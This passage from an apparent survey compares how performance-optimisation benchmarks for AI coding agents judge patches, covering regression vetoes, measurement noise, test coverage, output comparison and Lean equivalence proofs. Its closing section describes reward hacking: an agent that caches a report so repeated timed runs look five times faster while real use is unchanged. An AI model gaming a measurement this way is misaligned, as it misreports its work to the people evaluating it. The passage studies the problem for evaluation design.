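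PerfAgent solved 39.2% of GSO tasks at an average cost of $2.88 per task. Five separate OpenHands runs, with the best patch chosen using the hidden tests, solved 26.5% at $11.01, so PerfAgent's improvement does not come only from spending more. The extra rounds helped Kimi K2, a weaker open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, much less, raising its GSO score only from 3.9% to 5.9%. Deng and colleagues found that open models often failed to identify the relevant part of a profile or to make the change it indicated.

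## Requiring no regressions on other workloads

A patch can match the human fix on the code it was meant to speed up and still slow down other code. PerfBench therefore requires an improvement "without causing regressions to other benchmarks". Garg and colleagues argue that developers accept a performance fix only if performance doesn't get worse elsewhere in the codebase. Applying this condition requires deciding which workloads to check, whether to compare time or memory, and how much worse a result may get.

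### Defining a regression

For a workload w and a quantity q, such as time or peak memory, let b(w, q) be the cost on the base code and p(w, q) the cost after the patch. With a tolerance t, the patch causes a regression if

```
p(w, q) > (1 + t) × b(w, q)
```

With t = 0.05, a workload that took 100 milliseconds may take up to 105. PerfBench has no published tolerance, so on a literal reading t is 0.

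A strict veto rejects the patch if the inequality holds for any workload and quantity that the harness checks. The verdict therefore depends on the list of workloads, and in PerfBench the agent writes that list itself. SWE-fficiency has one workload per task, so it has no others to check for regressions. Sehgal and colleagues also describe GSO and SWE-Perf as single-workload suites. That description is slightly inaccurate for GSO, which runs several performance tests per task, but those tests all target the code that the human fix sped up. A patch that slowed an unrelated part of NumPy would probably not affect their results.

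A regression can also depend on the machine. When Chen and colleagues replayed SWE-fficiency's human fixes, 28 failed at least once to beat the base code on the workloads they were meant to improve. Their effects on other workloads may vary just as much.

### Twice as fast, with twice the memory

Suppose the shop's report server starts caching finished sales tables. An average report now takes 2 seconds instead of 4, but peak memory rises from 300 MB to 600 MB.

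If a patch makes a workload twice as fast but uses more memory, a suite that measures only time records the speedup and misses the extra memory. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in GSO. PerfBench could pass or fail the patch, depending on whether higher memory use counts as a regression on a workload that got faster.

FormulaCode would count both effects if the project's developers had written one workload for time and one for memory. The ratios would be 2 and 0.5, with a geometric mean of √(2 × 0.5) = 1, the same as for an empty patch. Doubling the memory would therefore cancel out halving the time, whatever the absolute amounts. On a server with 64 GB, another 300 MB hardly matters. But if the cache raised memory use from 2.5 GB to 5 GB, the program would no longer fit on the 4 GB machines that Sehgal and colleagues use.

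One way to compare the time saved with the extra memory is by cost. Some cloud services bill by the gigabyte-second, so the bill stays the same: 0.3 GB × 4 s = 1.2 GB-seconds before the change and 0.6 GB × 2 s = 1.2 GB-seconds after. On a rented server with memory to spare, the cache adds nothing to the bill. A fixed memory limit for each task would be easier to defend than a ban on any increase, but someone would have to choose it.

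A patch that improves one measure can worsen others besides time and memory. Garg and colleagues point out that PerfBench ignores network use, disk use and the delay that users notice.

### Faster on large inputs, slower on small ones

Replacing the shop's list with a set shortens the nightly report by 9 seconds (from 12 to 3) but lengthens each checkout lookup by 0.3 milliseconds (from 0.2 to 0.5). The patch therefore saves time overall if the shop has fewer than 30,000 checkouts a day, but a strict veto on regressions rejects it no matter how few there are.

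The veto does give the agent a reason to look for something better:

```python
def returning(today, past):
    if len(today) > 2:
        past = set(past)
    return [c for c in today if c in past]
```

For one or two customers, the function searches the list as before. For three or more, it builds a set, which takes less time than searching the list repeatedly. The nightly report is still faster than it was originally, and the checkout is no slower. However, the code is more complicated, and its cut-off suits the current number of past customers but might not suit a different number.

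Some regressions are unavoidable, however. An index that speeds up database searches makes every insertion slower, because the program has to update the index too. A rule against any regression would therefore exclude adding an index, which is one of the most common performance fixes.

### False alarms from many workloads

A longer list of workloads is more likely to expose a real regression, but it also gives noise more chances to fail a harmless patch. Suppose that an unchanged workload falsely shows a gain 2.5% of the time and a loss 2.5% of the time, and that the errors on different workloads are independent. With k workloads, an empty patch shows no loss with probability 0.975^k, and neither a loss nor a gain with probability 0.95^k. It passes "one better, none worse" if it shows at least one gain and no loss:

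```
P(empty patch passes) = 0.975^k − 0.95^k
```

Now take a real fix that clearly improves one workload and leaves the other k − 1 unchanged. It fails if any of those shows a false loss:

```
P(real fix fails) = 1 − 0.975^(k − 1)
```

| Workloads | Empty patch passes | Real fix to one workload fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 17.8% | 20.4% |
| 27 | 25.4% | 48.2% |
| 59 | 17.6% | 77.0% |
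| 265 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

An empty patch is most likely to pass when a task has 27 workloads. With more workloads, a false loss becomes so likely that the rule rejects almost every patch, good or bad. One FormulaCode task, from the astronomy library Astropy, has 59 workloads, and the average task has about 265.

In practice the errors are correlated. A background process can slow down a dozen workloads that run one after another, and many workloads call the same function with different data. False losses therefore cluster, so more evaluations have none and the real fix fails less than 77% of the time. If the errors were perfectly correlated across all 59 workloads, it would fail only 2.5% of the time. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false losses, which is 58 × 0.025, or about 1.5 per evaluation.

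### Stricter tests, margins and repeat runs

One remedy is to require stronger evidence before counting a regression on any workload. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests, so an overall rate of 5% across 59 workloads requires p < 0.05 ÷ 59, or about 0.00085, for each. Holm's version is slightly less strict because it applies this threshold only to the smallest p-value, then 0.05 ÷ 58 to the next smallest, and so on until one fails. With the two-sided Mann-Whitney test, either correction requires at least seven runs of each version. With five runs, the test cannot give a p-value below about 0.008, so no regression would count, however large.

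Another remedy is to ignore any change smaller than a tolerance margin of, say, 5%. The harness can also rerun the flagged workloads and count a change only if it appears in both runs.

The next table compares these remedies for 59 workloads, assuming that the measured change in runtime follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The last column gives the chance of noticing a real 5.6% slowdown on one workload.

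| Rule for each workload | Empty patch passes | Real fix to one workload fails | 5.6% slowdown noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.6% | 77.0% | 80% |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.4% | 2.4% | 30% |
| 5% margin | 21.4% | 30.3% | 62% |
| 10% margin | almost never | almost never | 1% |
| Repeat flagged losses only | 74.8% | 3.6% | 64% |
| Repeat flagged gains and losses | 3.5% | 3.6% | 64% |

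Rerunning only the workloads that show a loss removes nearly all the false losses but leaves the false gains, so three out of four empty patches pass. A margin that applied only to losses would have the same flaw.

Rerunning the workloads that show either a gain or a loss looks best here, and it takes little extra computing because noise flags only about three of the 59 workloads. It works only if the second run's measurement errors are independent of the first's. An unlucky memory layout could slow the same workload twice unless the harness starts a new container for the second run.

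A wide margin is simple and almost eliminates false alarms, but small losses can add up in a real project. Ten successive patches that each slow the program by 4% would all pass a 5% margin and together make it 48% slower.

Under all these rules, a workload counts as unharmed unless the measurements show otherwise, so imprecise measurements make a harmful patch more likely to pass. When medical researchers test whether a new drug is no worse than an old one, they often assume it is worse until the evidence shows it isn't. A harness could likewise require 95% confidence that each workload is less than 5% slower. With the noise assumed above, a harmless patch would almost never meet that standard on all 58 unchanged workloads. With roughly four times as many runs, it would pass 95% of the time.

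### Continuous testing in Python projects

The projects in FormulaCode keep their workloads in the format of asv, which can run them on every commit. It builds each commit in a separate environment, warms up each workload and takes 2 to 40 measurements, stopping once the estimate has settled. According to Sehgal and colleagues, asv reports a difference between two versions only if the Mann-Whitney test gives p < 0.002. When there are too few measurements to reach that level, the versions' 99% confidence intervals must not overlap.

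That is much stricter than the customary 0.05, which is necessary when a project runs hundreds of workloads on every commit. Even so, under the independence assumption, a change with no effect would show a false gain on at least one of 265 workloads about 23% of the time.

This matters for FormulaCode because a human fix needs a significant gain on only one workload to become a task. Sehgal and colleagues therefore repeated the selection with Holm's correction. It removed 35 of the 957 tasks and none of the 108 on which they tested agents, so nearly all the human fixes still show a significant gain after correcting for the number of tests.

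One task involves a serious regression in Shapely, a geometry library. Version 2.1 added code to warn about an outdated way of passing arguments, and this code inspected the function's signature on every call. One user reported that creating 1,000 polygons took about 0.1 seconds, up from 0.015 in version 2.0.7. Another found that a program spent only 17 of its 66 seconds on the actual work. Shapely has asv workloads, yet the slowdown reached a release, either because the workloads didn't detect it or because nobody acted on the results. A regression this large would far exceed a 10% margin.

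### Averages instead of a veto

The alternative to a veto is to combine the speedups of all workloads into one number, so that gains can offset losses. How much they offset depends on the kind of average. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster, for speedups of 0.1 and 1,000. The geometric mean is √(0.1 × 1,000) = 10, which looks excellent. GSO uses the harmonic mean:

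```
harmonic mean = n ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + ... + 1/sₙ)
              = 2 ÷ (10 + 0.001) ≈ 0.2
```

The harmonic mean equals the overall speedup when every test takes equally long on the base code. Two tests that each took one second would now take 10 seconds and 0.001 seconds, so the total would rise from 2 seconds to about 10.

| Speedups | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Strict veto |
|---|---|---|---|
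| 0.1 and 1,000 | 10 | 0.2 | Fails |
| 0.4 and 4 (the shop's set) | 1.26 | 0.73 | Fails |
| 0.5 and 2 (the cache) | 1 | 0.8 | Fails |
| 0.95 and 4 | 1.95 | 1.54 | Fails |
| 1 and 1,000 | 31.6 | 2.0 | Passes |

Shetty and colleagues also considered a "risk-adjusted" geometric mean, which lowers the score when speedups vary a lot between tests. They rejected it because it penalizes large speedups as well as slowdowns. With the penalty strength set to 1, speedups of 1 and 1,000 would score about 0.08, far below the score of an empty patch, even though nothing got slower. The harmonic mean drops sharply when a test slows down but rises little for very large speedups.

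GSO takes the harmonic mean of the agent's speed relative to the human fix across tests and requires at least 0.95, so a slow result on one test doesn't automatically fail a patch. With two tests, a patch that reaches 0.8 on one can pass by reaching 1.17 on the other, but a patch below 0.475 on either test fails regardless of the other result. With ten tests this limit drops to 0.095, so a patch could take ten times as long as the human fix on one test and still pass if it was fast enough on the rest. Because GSO compares patches with the human fix, it also doesn't penalize a patch for slowing down a test that the human fix slowed down equally.

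### FormulaCode's tasks and scores

FormulaCode has the most workloads per task of the suites compared here, so it is the best one for studying trade-offs, even though its workloads cover only about 41% of the code. Sehgal and colleagues found 766 actively maintained Python projects with asv workloads. From 105,074 merged pull requests, they kept 26,717 that met basic criteria and referred to an issue. A language model picked out 3,181 that seemed intended to improve performance, and another built working environments for 1,232 of them. A final check for a statistically significant gain left 957 tasks from 70 repositories.

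A task's speedup is the geometric mean over its workloads. If the patch breaks a test, every speedup counts as 1, as if the agent had changed nothing. Sehgal and colleagues then compare the agent with the human expert by subtraction:

```
advantage = agent's speedup − expert's speedup
```

An advantage of 0 means equal performance, and a negative value means that the expert did better. Suppose a task has four workloads, on which the expert's speedups are 2, 1, 1 and 0.8 and the agent's are 1.5, 1, 1 and 1. The geometric means are 1.125 and 1.107, so the agent's advantage is −0.018. The expert scores higher even though its patch makes one workload take 25% longer. Under a strict veto on regressions, the agent would pass and the expert would fail.

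Sehgal and colleagues also calculate the advantage separately for each module, class or function and average the results. This reduces the extra weight that the plain average gives to modules with more workloads, where a module with 200 counts 100 times as much as one with two. The number of workloads is a poor measure of importance, because asv counts a function tested on integers and on decimals as two workloads.

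### FormulaCode's results

Sehgal and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 108 of the tasks. They ran the models in OpenHands and in Terminus 2, an agent that gives the model only a command line.

| Agent | Model | Speedup | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | GPT-5 | 1.059 | −0.050 |
| Terminus 2 | Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 1.099 | −0.041 |
| Terminus 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.096 | −0.043 |
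| Terminus 2 | Qwen 3 Coder | 1.068 | −0.045 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 1.083 | −0.021 |
| OpenHands | Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 1.054 | −0.011 |
| OpenHands | Qwen 3 Coder | 1.035 | −0.030 |
| Human expert | – | 1.104 | 0 |

Every combination made the code faster overall, but none matched the experts. The advantages in the last column don't equal the differences between the speedups in the table. For OpenHands with Claude 4.0 Sonnet, the difference is −0.050, but the column lists −0.011. The printed definition doesn't explain this gap because it uses a geometric mean of the differences on single workloads, which makes no sense when some of them are negative. The advantages are safer to read as a ranking than as exact amounts.

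Most agents did relatively better with small, local changes than with changes across a whole module. All of them did poorly when the expert had moved work into faster compiled code or whole-array operations. Sehgal and colleagues report that every agent beat the experts on parallel execution and on batching work, but each of those categories contains only one of the 108 tasks. Speedups were not consistently lower on tasks newer than a model's training data, so memorized fixes probably don't explain the results.

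### Trade-offs between workloads

In a poster on an earlier version of FormulaCode, Sehgal and colleagues warned that "local gains often harm global performance". The 2026 results are milder, since all seven combinations had a positive overall effect. Sehgal and colleagues studied the trade-offs by averaging the lowest workload speedup from each task and comparing that average with the overall speedup.

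The experts had the highest overall speedup, but they also slowed some workloads considerably. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that experts are better at making trade-offs, accepting slowdowns on some workloads for larger speedups on others. That is plausible, but two features of the measurement weaken the evidence.

If 265 results each had independent noise of 2%, the worst workload would appear 5% to 6% slower even after an empty patch. Some of the experts' regressions may therefore be noise. Sehgal and colleagues call the experts' regressions "large" in one place and "modest" in another.

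The other problem is that about half of the agents' patches broke a test and were scored as no change. This makes the agents' regressions look smaller than they were and lowers their overall speedup. For Terminus 2 with Claude 4.0 Sonnet, 55 of 108 patches were rejected. If its overall gain of 9.9% is roughly an average over tasks, the 53 valid patches gained about 20% on average, compared with the experts' 10% over all tasks. The valid patches may come from easier tasks, but broken code could explain more of the gap than poor trade-offs do.

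The instructions may also have contributed. They told agents to run only the relevant workloads and discouraged running the full suite because it takes too long. At ten seconds each, 265 workloads would take 44 minutes to run once, longer than the 38 minutes an agent spent on an average task. The prompt's list of principles puts correctness before speed but doesn't mention slowdowns in other workloads. An agent that followed these instructions could easily cause a regression without noticing.

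### Hidden losses and forbidden gains

With 265 workloads, an average can hide a very large slowdown. If a patch makes one workload ten times slower and leaves the rest alone, the geometric mean speedup is 0.1^(1/265), or about 0.991. A 1% gain on all the other workloads would raise the mean above 1, even though users who depend on the slow workload would be worse off.

A rule that rejects any patch with a regression would catch that loss, but it would also reject fixes that maintainers have good reason to accept. If even some of the regressions in FormulaCode's expert patches are real, PerfBench's rule would fail patches that the projects merged, including patches with the best overall results.

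A rule could combine the two by requiring a gain on average and limiting the loss on any single workload, say to 10% after a repeat run. The human fix can help set the limit. Sehgal and colleagues distinguish workloads that the agent's fix slows but the human fix speeds up from workloads that both fixes slow down. They regard the second kind of slowdown as usually an intentional trade-off, so a harness could reject the first kind and allow the second. This would require a human fix for every task, and it would excuse any slowdown that the developers caused by accident.

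## Requiring the existing tests to pass

A patch that speeds up one workload and slows down no others may still make the program produce wrong results. PerfBench therefore requires every unit test already in the repository to pass.

If they all pass, the patched program meets every expectation that a developer wrote down, on the inputs in the tests. Nothing follows about other inputs, or about behaviour that no test checks. The tests are also older than the patch, and the people who wrote them could not know which code somebody would later rewrite for speed. Suppose an agent repairs the shop's function and adds a fast path for the checkout:

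```python
def returning(today, past):
    if len(today) == 1:
        return today
    past = set(past)
    return [c for c in today if c in past]
```

The fast path never looks the customer up, so it now counts every new customer at the checkout as returning. `test_returning` passes because it has three customers in `today` and so never reaches the faulty line. The nightly report and the checkout both run faster, and the patch meets all three of PerfBench's conditions.

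### Tests that fail before the patch, or at random

Many repositories contain tests that fail with any patch, for instance because they need a network connection or an older version of a library. Read literally, PerfBench's condition would reject every patch in these repositories, including the developers' own. FormulaCode avoids this by requiring only that tests that pass on the base code still pass. SWE-fficiency requires only the tests that pass after the human fix to pass, so an agent may break a test that the human fix also broke. Ma and colleagues instruct the agent not to worry about tests that already fail.

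Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on identical code, are harder to deal with. Ma and colleagues run the tests ten times and drop any that give inconsistent results. A test that fails one run in five has about an 89% chance of being dropped, but one that fails one run in a hundred has only a 10% chance. Rare failures matter because an average SWE-fficiency task has about 54,000 required tests. If each failed independently once in a million runs, a harmless patch would still fail at least one test about 5% of the time.

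If the harness reran each failed test and counted it as passed when the second run succeeded, it could miss intermittent failures caused by the patch. These typically occur when two parts of a program run at once and the result depends on which finishes first. Running the same test many times on both the base code and the patched code would show whether the patch had made failures more frequent.

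### How SWE-fficiency chooses its tests

Ma and colleagues started with 96,457 pull requests from nine Python projects. About 9,300 mentioned performance and did not change the test files. The researchers discarded those that changed only comments or documentation. For each of the rest, they built a working copy of the project and ran its tests, recording which lines each test executed (line coverage). They kept a pull request only if at least one existing test ran code that the human fix had edited. That left 1,041 candidates, for which they then wrote workloads.

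SWE-fficiency excludes pull requests that change tests because a new test usually means new behaviour, and new behaviour can affect speed for reasons unrelated to optimization. But a careful developer who rewrites a function for speed may also add a test for the case that the new code is most likely to get wrong. The filter therefore excludes fixes for which the developer thought the existing tests were not enough.

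The required tests for each task are those that run code edited by the human fix. Ma and colleagues argue that a test that never runs the edited code cannot reveal a fault in it, and would only add time and random failures. That holds for the human fix, but an agent may edit different code. Most of the improvement in the human fixes came from functions that the agents never edited, so the required tests may miss an agent's changes altogether. This is less likely because tests that run other code in the same class or module also count, and agents edited the same files as the humans more than half the time. Measuring coverage again for each agent's patch, and adding any tests that run the code it changed, would cover most of the changes that the required tests still miss.

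Coverage also shows only that a test ran a line, not that the test would fail if the line were wrong. Mutation testing checks this by planting small faults in a program and counting how many make a test fail. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, planted 36 faults in nine command-line programs. Tests from ProgramBench, an existing evaluation suite, caught 17 of them. A larger set of agent-written tests caught 28, and seven faults escaped both. Both sets of tests run whole programs from the outside, which makes small internal faults hard to detect, so good unit tests would probably do better. Even so, these results suggest that a passing suite does not prove that nothing changed.

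### Behaviour that tests rarely check

Optimizations tend to disturb a few kinds of behaviour that tests often ignore. One is order. An agent might shorten the shop's function to a single line:

```python
def returning(today, past):
    return list(set(today) & set(past))
```

`test_returning` passes because the expected answer contains only one customer. But a Python set does not keep the order of its entries, and it stores each entry once. For today's customers `[5, 3]`, both of whom have bought before, the original returns `[5, 3]` and the new version returns `[3, 5]`. The new version also lists a customer who came twice today only once, while the original lists them twice.

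A performance patch can also change a program's output through rounding. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A patch that splits a long sum across four cores changes the order. This is usually harmless, but the error can grow on unsuitable data.

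Unit tests also tend to call a function once and check the result immediately. Suppose an agent reduces the report server's memory use by writing every report into the same buffer. Two people who request reports at the same time could get a mixture of both, but a test that requests one report at a time would pass. A similar fault can occur even when requests don't overlap. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) found a matrix multiplication that returned its answer in the same piece of memory on every call, so a later result overwrote an earlier one. Reusing the memory was the reason for its recorded speedup of 4.04.

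Error cases are also easy to forget, and even the correct repair to `returning` changes one. If another shop identified customers by a list of store and number, such as `[2, 317]`, the original function would work, but the repaired one would raise an error because Python cannot put lists in a set. This is a bug only if the function is supposed to accept lists, which the test does not specify.

### Valid fixes that fail a test

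A test can also reject a good patch, if it checks how the program works instead of what it produces. Imagine this one in the shop's repository:

```python
def test_report_reads_every_sale():
    store = FakeStore(sales=500)
    nightly_report(store)
    assert store.reads == 500
```

`FakeStore` stands in for the database and counts how often the program reads from it. A patch that fetches 100 sales at a time needs only five reads and produces the same report, but it fails the test because the read count has changed. Tests that require an exact rounding error, the exact wording of a message or a particular order in an unordered collection also reject valid patches.

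Developers who meet such a test normally update it along with the code. An agent's update would have no effect, because the harness runs the old version. A benchmark can partly guard against this by dropping any old test that the human fix fails. SWE-fficiency's list of required tests includes only tests that the human fix passes. But if the human fix didn't change the database reads, the test stays on the list and fails an equally valid fix that does change them. Finding out how often this happens would require reading the failed tests.

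### Broken patches in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Ma and colleagues ran 11 language models in the agent OpenHands on all 498 SWE-fficiency tasks. These results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Fails tests | Correct but slower than base code | Faster than base code, not human fix | Faster than human fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 15% | 4% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 4% | 32% | 46% |
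| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 19% | 5% | 44% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19% | 18% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | 22% | 11% | 42% | 24% |
| Kimi K2-0905 | 26% | 11% | 44% | 19% |
| GLM-4.6 | 33% | 13% | 38% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 12% | 32% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 14% | 34% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 18% | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45% | 15% | 27% | 13% |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different failure rates for several models and a clearly different one, 38%, for Kimi K2. The agent software made a difference for GPT-5 mini, whose failure rate was 45% in OpenHands but about 26% in SWE-agent. The other two models that Ma and colleagues tried in both agents did slightly worse in SWE-agent.

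Some of these failures may come from tests that the agents never ran. Ma and colleagues give the agent a command for running any test file but do not say which tests will count. They also warn it that running all the tests may take a long time. The agent has to find the relevant tests itself, which the researchers regard as part of the job, since an engineer who optimizes unfamiliar code has to do the same.

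In Accelerate Bench (November 2026), Liu and colleagues ran 16 agents once on each of 32 tasks, and 472 of the 512 outcomes (92%) were correct. The model provider's safety system stopped three of the 40 failed runs, so at most 37 failures came from the agents' own work. Every agent was correct on at least 26 tasks.

Better models explain only part of the difference. Accelerate Bench gives agents eight hours and a public test they can use to check their outputs as often as they like, while SWE-fficiency's agents had three hours and no such check. But models have also improved on SWE-fficiency itself. Claude Opus 4.5 later produced a correct patch that ran faster than the base code on 90% of the tasks, so it broke tests on at most 10%.

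### Comparing complete outputs

A performance fix is easier to check than most other changes because the base code already gives the right answers. A harness can run both versions on any input and compare the results, so nobody has to write down the expected answer. A few random lists of customers would expose both faulty versions of `returning`. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested this approach on 24 small programs, nine of which contained deliberate mistakes of the kind language models make. Random inputs and a more precise reference calculation exposed all nine and raised no false alarms on the other 15.

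GSO's performance tests compare results as well as times, so they check the correctness of the code that the patch is supposed to speed up, on inputs large enough to time. A patch that reordered the customers in the nightly report would fail if the script compared the whole report and not just its length. A language model wrote these checks, and their quality depends on which parts of the results its scripts compare.

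FormulaCode adds snapshot tests to the projects' unit tests. A snapshot test records what a workload returns and compares it with a reference result. Each task has so many workloads that adding these tests checks far more behaviour than the unit tests alone, although they can't check a workload that returns nothing. Sehgal and colleagues checked the unit tests by hand for the 108 tasks on which they ran agents, but not for the other 849.

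Accelerate Bench has the most demanding checks of the three. In the SU2 airflow simulation, a program must complete all 250 iterations on a grid of 10,216 elements and write five complete snapshots of the flow. In the text-generation task, it must recover correctly from its saved checkpoint. An agent therefore cannot make the program run faster by skipping a step that the timed run doesn't obviously need.

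Liu and colleagues tested the checks on 14 specially prepared programs for two of the tasks. All six valid programs passed, and all eight invalid ones failed the check they were meant to fail. Four of the invalid programs were variants of attention, a calculation that language models use. These four had passed unit tests, which run a component on its own, and failed only when the complete application ran. This is direct evidence that unit tests can miss invalid programs. It is more limited evidence that the new checks are reliable, because a check that catches only 69% of faults would still catch all eight about 5% of the time, and the other 30 tasks had no such trial.

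All these comparisons need a tolerance for rounding, and any tolerance will miss some faults or reject some correct programs. Shah and Shrestha cite an experiment in which tolerances fitted to each operation raised the share of planted faults detected from 73% to 82%. The fitted tolerances also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct programs, while the old tolerance had rejected none.

### An audit of accepted GPU kernels

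Ye and colleagues go further and argue that tests are the wrong tool for judging optimizations. As part of their evidence, they cite Shah and Shrestha's audit, which found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) accepted by one optimization harness.

Shah and Shrestha took their kernels from public training data for a system called Dr. Kernel. Each kernel replaces a standard component of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The data don't record whether a kernel was correct, so the researchers treated a recorded speedup as a sign that the harness had accepted it. They removed kernels that they could not test fairly, which left 2,638. Of these, 1,639 (62.1%) failed at least one of their checks, and 1,043 (39.5%) had a failure that did not depend on the tolerance chosen, such as returning different results on identical runs.

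One check accounts for most of the 1,043 failures. It places infinities and NaNs (NaN, "not a number", marks an undefined result) in the input and tests whether they appear in the output wherever the original component would produce them. The check failed 868 kernels, often because they returned an ordinary number instead. Without it, the failure rate falls from 39.5% to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha have a reasonable case for including the check, because the kernels are supposed to be drop-in replacements, and a kernel that hides a NaN during training hides a warning that something has gone wrong. But the 39.5% rate overstates the share of kernels that get ordinary arithmetic wrong.

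The standard test in this field, from the suite KernelBench, runs a kernel on five random inputs of one fixed shape and accepts small differences in output. It passed 1,487 kernels that failed the stricter checks, and failed only 14 that passed them. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 disputed cases by hand. They judged that 16 were broken outright and that eight depended on the tolerance, and they set aside seven as out of scope. In a second collection, from the company Sakana AI, 20.2% of 213 kernels failed, nearly all because they could not handle inputs of another shape.

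There is no good reason to expect a rate like 39.5% in PerfBench or SWE-fficiency, because test suites that developers have built up over years cover far more than five random inputs of one shape.

### Proving that two programs are equivalent

Ye and colleagues ask the agent for a mathematical proof along with the faster code. If *f* is the original function and *f′* the replacement, the agent must prove

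```
for every input x,  f(x) = f′(x)
```

in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Verified software usually needs a written specification of what the program should do, which is hard to get right. Here the original function serves as the specification.

The agent works on the code and the proof together. If a proof fails, the agent may revise it, prove a smaller fact first, or choose a version of the code that is easier to reason about. A separate checker then copies the new code and proof into a fresh repository, where the original function is unchanged, and rejects any proof that relies on extra assumptions. The checker also ensures that the program that runs is the one the proof describes.

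In one task, the original function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the most numbers one can pick from left to right so that each is larger than the last. It tries both taking and skipping each number, which can take 2ⁿ steps for *n* numbers. The agent's version works backwards through the list and keeps a table of the best length from each position, which takes about *n*² steps. On the test inputs, the time fell from 1.4 seconds to 0.3 milliseconds. The hard part was proving that each table entry matches the original search's result, whatever number came before.

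With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent produced faster, proved versions of 156 of the 189 standalone functions. Most gains were small, with a median speedup of 1.12 over all 189, but 38 functions became more than twice as fast.

Ye and colleagues needed complete applications in Lean to test the method, so they built a system that translates programs from C, C++, Go and Rust and compares each translation with its original on many inputs. Agents then made 92 proved rewrites in 17 translated programs. All 92 functions became faster, with an average speedup of 1.86x. Of 51 application workloads, 47 improved, and the average speedup across all 51 was 1.12x.

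The method is still far from everyday use. Even after optimization, the translated programs took almost seven times as long as the originals on average, and only three of the 51 workloads ran faster than in the original program. The proofs also cover only the step from one Lean version to another. Across the 40 programs that Ye and colleagues translated, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed, so some behaviour had changed before optimization began. The researchers suggest a more direct approach for Rust, where a tool can translate some functions into Lean for the proof while the Rust code itself keeps running.

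The method does not yet handle file and network access or concurrency. It also currently requires exactly equal results, which rules out changes in rounding, so the four-core sum would fail however accurate it was. Ye and colleagues propose proving instead that the two results differ by no more than a stated amount. They acknowledge that someone would have to choose that amount, and that setting it too high could let an agent drop behaviour users rely on. The method also relies on Lean's compiler to turn the proved code into a correct program. A proof of equality does not show whether the code is faster, so it could replace PerfBench's condition on tests but neither of its conditions on performance.

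Proofs also require extra effort from the agent. Of the 54 functions whose first attempt brought no gain, 21 succeeded on a retry. The experiment had no comparison group without the proof requirement, so it is unclear how many good optimizations the agent abandoned because it could not prove them.

Automatic checkers can take less effort when the programs are simple enough. Researchers used *ProofWright*, a system in which agents verify GPU kernels, to prove that 74% of the kernels in one part of KernelBench use memory and parallel threads safely. This took about three minutes per kernel. They could show that a kernel gives the same answers as the original only for a class of kernels that process each element of the data separately. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues) presents a checker that establishes equivalence for machine-learning kernels, whether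 a person, a language model or a compiler optimized them. No comparable tool exists for a library like pandas, where one function may accept numbers, dates, text and missing values.

### What a failed test costs

In PerfBench and GSO, an agent fails the whole task if its patch breaks a single test, and in Accelerate Bench an incorrect program earns no reward. SWE-fficiency and FormulaCode score a patch that breaks tests as if the agent had never edited the code. In all five suites, a broken patch gets the same result as an empty one, but the suites differ in how much an agent loses by taking a risk.

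In the earlier example, the shop's stock count runs in 60 seconds on the base code and 12 seconds after the human fix. Suppose an agent has a safe patch that takes 20 seconds and could try a riskier one that would take 12 seconds but might break a test. The last column gives the highest risk of a broken test at which the riskier patch still has the better expected result, assuming one workload and no noise.

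| Suite | Empty or broken patch | Safe patch | Bolder patch, if correct | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerfBench | Fails | Passes | Passes | None |
| Accelerate Bench | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 17% |
| SWE-fficiency | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 50% |
| FormulaCode (speedup) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 50% |
| GSO | Fails | Fails | Passes | Any |

PerfBench gives the agent no reason to take the risk, and GSO gives it every reason, because the safe patch fails anyway. (Averaging over many tasks changes the calculation somewhat for SWE-fficiency and FormulaCode.)

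Scoring a broken patch the same as an empty one makes sense for a project that runs its tests before accepting any change. The maintainers would reject the patch, keep the old code and lose only some time. This scoring makes less sense for someone who lets an agent change a running system, because a wrong sales report, for example, is worse than a slow one.

It can also make an unreliable agent look good. Terminus 2 with Claude 4.0 Sonnet had the highest average speedup in FormulaCode, but about half its patches broke a test.

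## Patches that meet every condition without a real improvement

Suppose an agent leaves the slow code in the shop's nightly report unchanged and adds a few lines that keep the finished report in memory and return that copy if the program requests the same report again. The harness times the report five times in a row on the same sales data. The first call takes 12 seconds and the other four take almost no time, so the average falls from 12 seconds to 2.4, a speedup of 5. The report is correct, the tests pass and no other workload gets slower. But the shop runs the report once a night on new sales data, so it still takes 12 seconds.

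This patch succeeds under PerfBench's rule. BenchmarkDotNet would even exaggerate the speedup, because the only real calculation would happen during the untimed warm-up.

A patch like this is a shortcut: it raises the measured result by exploiting the evaluation, without making the software faster for its users. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. An agent can do it without intending to deceive anyone, since an agent trying to lower the time a script prints may discover that saving the answer lowers it. Unlike an ordinary bug that the tests miss, a shortcut makes the measured gain misleading.

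### Kinds of shortcut

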